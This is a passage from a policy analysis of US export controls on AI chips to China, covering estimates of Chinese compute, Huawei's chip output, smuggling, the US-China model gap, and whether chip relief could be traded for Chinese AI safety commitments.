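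Nobody outside China can check these totals directly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems. Individual sites are easier to study. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia from company disclosures and satellite images of its cooling equipment. By August 2026 the site held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and drew 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's Blackwell racks need about a third as much power for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI puts the site at 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

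The controls explain only part of this gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. On these figures, American companies would get 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, they would still get four times as much if spending stayed the same.

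Some Chinese companies would probably spend more on chips if Nvidia could sell them its best ones. But they also have less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was short of chips, not money, though DeepSeek, unlike most of its rivals, had a hedge fund behind it.

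### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, each doing about seven times as much arithmetic. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty range. China's total is higher because other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips.

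Epoch AI reached the Huawei figure by working out how many chips Huawei could equip from each source of memory, because its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 510,000, which provide about two-fifths of the total compute, depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

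After that, Huawei's output will depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making now.

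The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. By that measure, Huawei's 2028 output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Huawei also connects far more chips into a single fast system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for its weaker chips. However, its software is much less mature, so its chips probably do less useful work than their specifications suggest.

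A lack of advanced chipmaking tools limits the quality of Chinese chips. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this two-to-one advantage through 2030, because both companies are improving.

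Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, of which 70 per cent work. At the same density of defects, the share of working chips at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a machine can print, would be

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12.

Huawei has reduced the size of the processors in its newest Ascend chips to about 400 square millimetres and joins two of them in each package. For a processor of that size, the same formula gives 35 per cent.

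The number of wafers matters less for now. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most a third of them. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for TSMC on similar processes, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

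Relaxing the controls could add a lot to China's computing power, though the estimates are rough. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, and about as much as ChinaTalk estimates China has in total. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia could send China that many only if it had shipped six million H200s to American users.

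### Chips that reach China anyway

The largest recent smuggling estimate is from Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who wrote on 4 December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, whereas China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia would therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China.

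That mismatch alone proves little, because trade statistics rarely agree and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at the price. In the Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures, the average price is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and it rose sharply in 2026. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips costs about that much, and ordinary servers cost far less. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

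The trade data support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. The $11 billion in the trade data would buy 27,500 eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each. At about 14 kilowatts per server, they would draw about 385 megawatts, about a quarter of the claimed total. Evidence for the rest has to come from earlier years and from SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest single source, and the $11 billion may leave many of them out.

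Customs totals also don't show which chips were imported, whether BIS had licensed them, who uses them, or whether they are running. Some H200s entered China legally in 2026, and Chinese customs might record those as Taiwanese too.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of chip diversion into one with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists alleged had gone missing or reached China by the end of 2025. It assumes that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade and adjusts for false or overstated allegations, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handled, which gives 700,000. The detection rate is largely a guess, drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI says it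 is the main source of uncertainty.

Earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made the first detailed one and used it in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* to call for stronger enforcement. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the estimate into 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled to China (90 per cent range) |
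|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents |

The first three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The range in the last row depends on the mix of chips, since newer ones do more arithmetic per watt. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may not disagree much. If all of the $11 billion went to Blackwell servers, it would add about 550,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to Epoch AI's 660,000, for a total of 1.2 million.

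Public records probably miss most of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only the chips named in them. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him, according to Quartz. PBS News reported that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

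Smuggling has raised China's own stock of compute by perhaps half, but it has not cancelled the effect of the controls. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could get enough good chips legally.

### How far behind are the models?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's combined index of test results has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In its spring 2026 tests, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

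In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers, placed K3 below the leading American models on cyber tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former American official, called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and cited that assessment to dispute Moonshot's claim that K3 matched the best American models.

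K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that it had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. The model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

The size of the gap depends on the test. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that models with downloadable weights, which now include the leading Chinese ones, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. The shortest recent estimates, including the one in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now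 just 4 months behind*, may therefore understate the gap.

Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China has a fifth of the American total and both totals grow at that rate, China now has as much compute as the United States had about 21 months ago (log 5 / log 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years). If national compute alone determined the quality of models, Chinese models should also be about 21 months behind.

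Chinese companies make up the rest of the shortfall with efficient training methods, published American research, and the answers of American models, which they can use as training data. American companies complain about this last practice. A country can also concentrate its chips on a few training runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the controls, and released it seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's composite of tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

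Benchmarks also measure how well one copy of a model does a task, not how many copies a country can run, which is probably what the controls restrict most.

### Will the controls bind harder or wear off?

One reading is that the controls already hold back Chinese AI and will do so more over time. Huawei is running out of foreign memory, and Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's best chip, now about seven times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's, will be 17.5 times as fast next year. Frontier training runs are also growing, and a Chinese laboratory that could match a run on 10,000 chips through clever engineering might not match one on a million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". Clark has an interest in that view because Anthropic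 competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for the controls.

The opposing view is that the controls are building the Chinese industry that will make them useless. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they have disrupted chip companies at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, while DeepSeek built advanced models anyway and Huawei began rebuilding the whole supply chain in China. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips faster than their specifications suggest.

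So far Chinese chips have done better at running models than at training them. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CNAS found that only two of the notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were starting to power training runs, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats Meituan's claim as untested.

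The controls don't fully explain Huawei's progress. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. In 2025, after Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. That suggests Beijing would protect Huawei's market even if the controls ended, at least against a weak American chip.

Both readings could be right about different things. Huawei could make fifteen times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026 and still make less than Nvidia does today. If reaching AGI takes a fixed amount of compute, China might get there on its own chips a few years late, and the controls would have bought time. But if the outcome depends on how many AI workers each country can run, the relative gap in compute matters, and it is not closing.

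Three kinds of evidence could settle more of this by the end of 2027. The first is Huawei's output once the foreign memory has run out. If it reaches well over a million H100-equivalents in 2027 with Chinese memory alone, then Epoch AI's model is too pessimistic and the memory controls are losing their effect sooner than it predicts. The second is the grey-market price of Nvidia chips. If the premium fell while smuggling was getting harder, that would mean buyers had found Chinese chips good enough. The third is a model near the frontier trained entirely on Chinese chips, with enough published detail for outsiders to check.

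The November 2026 rule may provide the best evidence. If BIS refuses most of the licences that data centres abroad need by the February 2027 deadline, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented compute at about the same time. If Chinese models then fall further behind on private tests, rented compute was helping them keep up. If the gap doesn't change, Chinese companies need foreign chips less than Washington thinks, unless smuggling has replaced what they rented. Any effect would take time to appear, because models released in the spring of 2027 will have finished much of their training before the deadline.

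## Can relief from the controls buy Chinese cooperation?

Chinese companies are short of computing power, and the United States controls the best supply, so Washington could in principle trade chips for Chinese commitments on AI. The record so far is discouraging. Washington has twice let Nvidia sell China a chip it had previously banned, and both times Beijing kept most of the chips out. The two governments have reached modest agreements on AI, apparently without any relief in exchange. But Washington has never publicly offered China chips in return for an AI commitment, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

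### When relief works as an offer

Relief can buy cooperation only under three conditions:

1. The Chinese government prefers the relief to managing without it, using Huawei's chips and whatever foreign ones Chinese companies already get.
2. It expects the relief to last long enough to repay what it gives up.
3. It has no cheaper way to get the same thing.

Whether Beijing accepts relief in exchange for cooperation could depend entirely on how long it expects the relief to last. Suppose relief is worth one unit a year to China, and China loses four units, once, by letting inspectors into its largest data centres. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that Washington cancels the relief, it lasts ten years on average and the trade is good for China. If the chance is 50 per cent, it lasts two years on average, and Beijing should refuse even though it wants the chips.

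### Does Beijing want the chips?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay under the limits BIS set in October 2023. The chip had about 15 per cent of the computing power of an H200, but its fast memory made it useful for running models. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

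By the time H20 sales were legal again, Beijing no longer wanted the chips. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors and discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the ban began, but about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was keeping its three best chips from China, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting. It also gave them a reason to refuse relief, because he had in effect said that relief would keep China dependent.

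But the H20 was a weak chip, so the episode is little evidence of what Beijing would give for a good one. The H200 is a better test. By 11 May 2026, four months after easing its licensing policy, BIS had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The licences covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

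Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. That month Chinese officials began to let leading AI companies buy some. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might come to fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be less than a quarter of what BIS had licensed by May. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August.

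About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters got that figure from two unnamed people, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products in the quarter to 25 October, or roughly 90,000 chips at about $27,000 each. If Kessler was right in July, either most of the stockpile still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or it was smaller than reported.

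Chinese companies want H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. But any AI agreement would be with the Chinese government, which has been rationing H200s even though its own industry cannot yet match them.

Beijing may be rationing the chips because it wants to protect Huawei's market, expects Washington to cut off the supply again, or wants to look as if it does not need them before it bargains over better ones. The H200 sales do not show which reason matters most. They also came with no condition on AI, so they do not show whether Beijing would accept one.

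Beijing values foreign chips most for training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could. A joint project that trained its models abroad and let China run them domestically would therefore fit Beijing's policy fairly well.

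China may want access to American frontier models more than it wants chips. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave access only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in the commentary, calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. But a joint project would give China a frontier model, which might persuade Beijing to join even if more H200s would not.

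### Would Beijing expect the relief to last?

In under two years, beginning in April 2025, a single administration has stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, demanded a share of the revenue, approved the H200, attached conditions to it and restricted chip rentals abroad. The administration was still divided over advanced chip sales when it issued the remote-access rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. In the same week, a House committee published the list of H200 approvals. Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president.

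A licence does not guarantee delivery either. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. An American president could promise China chips in good faith, and the manufacturer could still decline to send them.

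Chinese officials say the United States has already broken its word. The foreign ministry said the remote-access rule ran counter to "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said much the same and asked Washington to return to consultation. Neither ministry said which understanding it meant, and the two governments have published none that covers remote access. But if Beijing believes there was one, it will trust the next American promise less.

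Beijing has responded by fulfilling its promises gradually. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned its lesson and would keep its promises "step by step", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China is on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Withholding the rest gives China leverage if Washington hardens its position.

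Washington could ease the chip controls in steps, each in return for Chinese cooperation. It might license a few thousand B200s for a project site in Geneva when Chinese laboratories shared their safety tests, and more when they admitted inspectors. Small steps would limit what either side lost if the other stopped cooperating. But each side would also gain less from each step, so neither government would have much reason to accept a serious constraint early on.

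### Can China get the chips more cheaply?

Chinese companies have other sources of compute, though most of them are worse. They can use Huawei's chips or smuggled ones, still rent compute abroad, and buy weaker Nvidia products that need no licence. In October 2026 Reuters reported large orders for one of these products, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had together asked for over 3 million of them, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation sales to China in the quarter to October.

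China may find it easiest to get relief from Washington itself, because it has shown that it can do so without promising anything on AI. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths, and factories in the United States and Europe soon faced shortages (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). In late May the United States stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China, and in early July it let them resume after Beijing agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. When the H20 ban ended that month, Bessent described the chip as something the Americans had used in the trade negotiations, although officials had earlier said the ban was not up for discussion.

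The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn, when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its wider rare-earth controls. Both measures were only weeks old. The 2022 chip controls stayed in place, as did China's April 2025 licence requirement, although Beijing promised to issue licences more freely. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi may extend it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

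The truce shows that the two governments can trade relief from export controls, even during a trade war. It is weaker evidence that they could trade chips for restraint in AI. American manufacturers know within weeks whether Chinese magnets have arrived, but a promise not to train a dangerous model is much harder to check. Beijing can also reimpose its rare earth controls and bargain with them again. If it let American inspectors into its data centres, it could send them home later but could not take back what they had learned. It would therefore rather offer rare earths than inspections.

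China gave even less in return for the H200, since its government made no public commitment. An American negotiator who now asked for an AI commitment in exchange for H200s would be offering something Washington had already released.

Washington can still offer licences for Blackwell and Rubin chips, permission for Chinese companies to rent large clusters abroad, and removals from the Entity List. These are also the kinds of relief that would matter most to a joint project. The November rule made one of them more valuable by withdrawing something Chinese companies had relied on, but that also makes the next American offer harder to believe. Washington will face this problem whenever it tightens the rules to gain leverage.

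### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They made some progress on AI at the first two meetings without any known concession on chips.

The United States and China agreed in May to begin a dialogue on AI more out of fear than for reasons of trade. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement about Mythos the turning point. After the summit, about five weeks later, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the governments. Both sides saw a danger to themselves, and neither needed a concession from the other to discuss it.

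Besides setting up the incident channel in September, the two governments planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The trade results were mostly in ordinary goods. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal.

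An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and requires China to give up very little, so Beijing had good reason to agree to it without getting chips. We can infer almost nothing from this about what it would want in return for accepting inspections, limiting secret training or lending its best researchers, all of which a joint project might need.

Washington has not asked for such things either. At the September meeting, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would probably insist that any limits on its models apply to American ones too, so a president who does not want limits at home has little reason to seek a Chinese promise to accept them, even if Chinese officials were willing to trade one for relief from the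 controls.

In October, weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, which China's commerce ministry strongly opposed, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). BIS then issued the remote-access rule three days before the meeting. Xi still went ahead with it and greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power.

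Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Reuters found no details or timetable in the Chinese account, and no mention of chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce. Trump said he and Xi had also discussed AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic AI safety rules. If that is right, Beijing agreed to the rules three days after Washington had tightened the chip controls, and did not do so in exchange for chip relief.

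The Shenzhen meeting therefore suggests that Beijing can keep talking about AI while it objects to the controls. The new rule may still have done damage. Beijing may have decided to wait until the truce negotiations to respond, or it may have shown its displeasure by offering less than it had planned.

### Do chips belong in the talks?

In Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, to loosen technology controls. She refused, saying the United States did not negotiate on national security. Many members of Congress take the same view. This position is simple, and it protects the controls from a president who wants a quick deal. But it became hard to maintain after Washington negotiated over several controls in the 2025 trade talks. It would also limit a joint project to arrangements that need no relief from the controls, such as a cluster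 in the United States.

An opposing view is that Washington should use the controls as leverage while it still can. Bessent's remarks about the H20 come close to this, and Forethought's plan relies on it by making chip access a benefit of membership. The argument for hurrying is that an offer of chips loses value as Huawei improves. Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's output before 2030, which suggests there is time, but Beijing's rationing of the H200 shows that the offer can lose value much sooner if Chinese leaders decide they would rather have fewer chips than depend on American ones.

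Linking trade to an unrelated concession can also backfire. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on whether Moscow let its citizens, chiefly Jews, emigrate. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The law was not the only cause, since emigration had begun to fall before it took effect, but Soviet leaders made clear that they would not accept a public condition on how they governed. Chinese leaders would probably react the same way to an American law that offered chips for inspections. A private understanding, with each government announcing its own steps, would have a better chance.

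Chinese officials argue that the controls are the obstacle to cooperation. The foreign ministry calls them "typical economic coercion", and the commerce ministry says they disrupt the stability of the chip industry. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, published soon after the tariff cuts of May 2025, proposed that the United States and China sign an AI safety treaty limiting development only when models came close to causing global threats. The two countries would then replace the unilateral controls by governing compute "on equal terms".

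The controls plausibly damage trust, since Chinese officials bring them up at almost every opportunity, but there is little evidence that lifting them would restore it. Beijing did not respond to the end of the H20 ban with any offer on AI, and Chinese officials have not said publicly what they would do if the remaining controls were lifted. If the US government lifted them first, it would be hoping for cooperation that China had not promised. The treaty in the article avoids this problem because the controls would be lifted only after both sides had signed.

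MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the AI talks, and they reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They propose regular exchanges between technical experts about a few shared dangers, such as cyber attacks, help with building weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for these dangers and what it does about them. Neither would adopt a safety measure only because the other did, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel".

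Their example is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that rule for its own reasons, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. They also cite the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 as a failure. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

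Supporters of tough controls can accept this separation too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to tighten the controls to keep the largest possible lead, but he also wants talks focused narrowly on safety. He goes further than MacCarthy and Schonander in seeking agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander warn supporters of tough controls that the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, just as China should not use them to loosen the controls.

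Keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue suits the present talks because each country gains from better testing even if the other does nothing. It works less well for a joint project, because parallel steps can deliver only what each government would do anyway, and few governments would open a secret laboratory to foreign inspectors without getting something in return. The project's negotiators would also have to settle who gets how much compute, so they could not leave chips to someone else. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a separate dialogue on export controls. The two governments could therefore build some trust in the safety talks and bargain over a project elsewhere, so that a dispute over B200s would not close the incident channel.

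### Security measures as currency

The most serious objection to trading relief is that it undermines the reason for having controls. If Washington will drop a security measure in exchange for money or rare-earth magnets, foreign governments may conclude that the danger was never as great as it said. After the H20 deal, Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, asked whether Lockheed Martin would next be allowed to sell F-35 fighters to China for a 15 per cent commission. Such trades also make it easier to believe Beijing's claim that Washington stretches the idea of national security, and countries that limit their own companies' sales at American request may see less reason to continue.

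Trading relief from the controls also gives both governments bad incentives. American officials might impose a rule mainly to have something to give up, and Chinese officials have learned that threatening rare-earth supplies can get a rule suspended. The law also limits how the American government can charge for relief. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. That is presumably why the government routes the H200 chips through the United States and collects its quarter of the revenue as an import tariff.

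Governments have nevertheless traded away important security measures without discrediting them. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe and offered to limit them if the Soviet Union limited its own. The first missiles arrived in 1983, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type. This didn't discredit NATO's reason for deploying the missiles, because the agreement also eliminated the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter.

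That suggests that whatever the United States gets in return for chips should reduce the danger that justified the control. A share of Nvidia's revenue or Chinese purchases of soybeans would not make Chinese weapons research less dangerous. Rare earths are a closer case, since American weapons makers need them. A Chinese commitment to let inspectors check that no military programme was using the project's chips would directly address the official worry. On this view, trading chips for an AI commitment is the only exchange that would leave the security case for the controls mostly intact, provided that inspectors can verify the commitment.

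Under the missile treaty, both sides destroyed their weapons, whereas a chip deal would give China hardware or models of lasting military use. Whether to offer relief also depends on what the controls are for. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Relief would shrink that lead even if China kept every promise, so an official who shares Sullivan's aim would refuse the trade.

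## Could relief be withdrawn if China broke the agreement?

Washington could close China's accounts on a hosted cluster within minutes, but it could not recover a chip in Shanghai or a method that an engineer had learned. A snapback, a provision agreed in advance that ends relief without new negotiations if a party cheats, can stop only what China has not yet received, and only after someone has noticed the cheating.

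### What Washington could take back

The table ranks the kinds of relief from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Relief | What ends when Washington withdraws it | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to hosted chips | All use, at once | Results and any weights it has already downloaded |
| Chip deliveries | Future shipments, repairs and software updates | Every chip already delivered, for several years |
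| Chipmaking tools | New machines, parts and service | Machines that go on making chips while they last |
| Know-how and model weights | Newer methods and models | Everything it has learned or copied |

Until chips ship, the US can stop them as easily as it can stop remote access, because BIS can revoke an export licence without notice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records list the roughly 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had licensed for China by May 2026 as "Approved, not shipped". If the records are right, Washington could have cancelled all of that relief in May before any of the chips shipped.

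Chipmaking tools are harder to take back because a factory can keep making chips with the ones it has, but they need a lot of upkeep. When BIS ended its open-ended permission for three Korean-owned plants in China, it expected more than 1,000 extra licence applications a year, or almost one a day for each plant, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Cutting off upkeep would therefore hurt a factory slowly and might not force it to close. American toolmakers reportedly withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC in October 2022, but YMTC stayed in business and has since expanded.

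Know-how and weights lose value only as better versions replace them. A cautious American negotiator would offer relief in the order the table lists it and might never offer the kinds in the last two rows.

### The chips China would keep

Suppose deliveries stop when China holds chips equal to 20 per cent of the leading project's compute. If the leader's compute then grows 2.5-fold a year and China adds none, China's chips equal 8 per cent of the leader's compute after one year. After two years they equal

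20% ÷ 2.5² = 3.2%.

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If these additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it.

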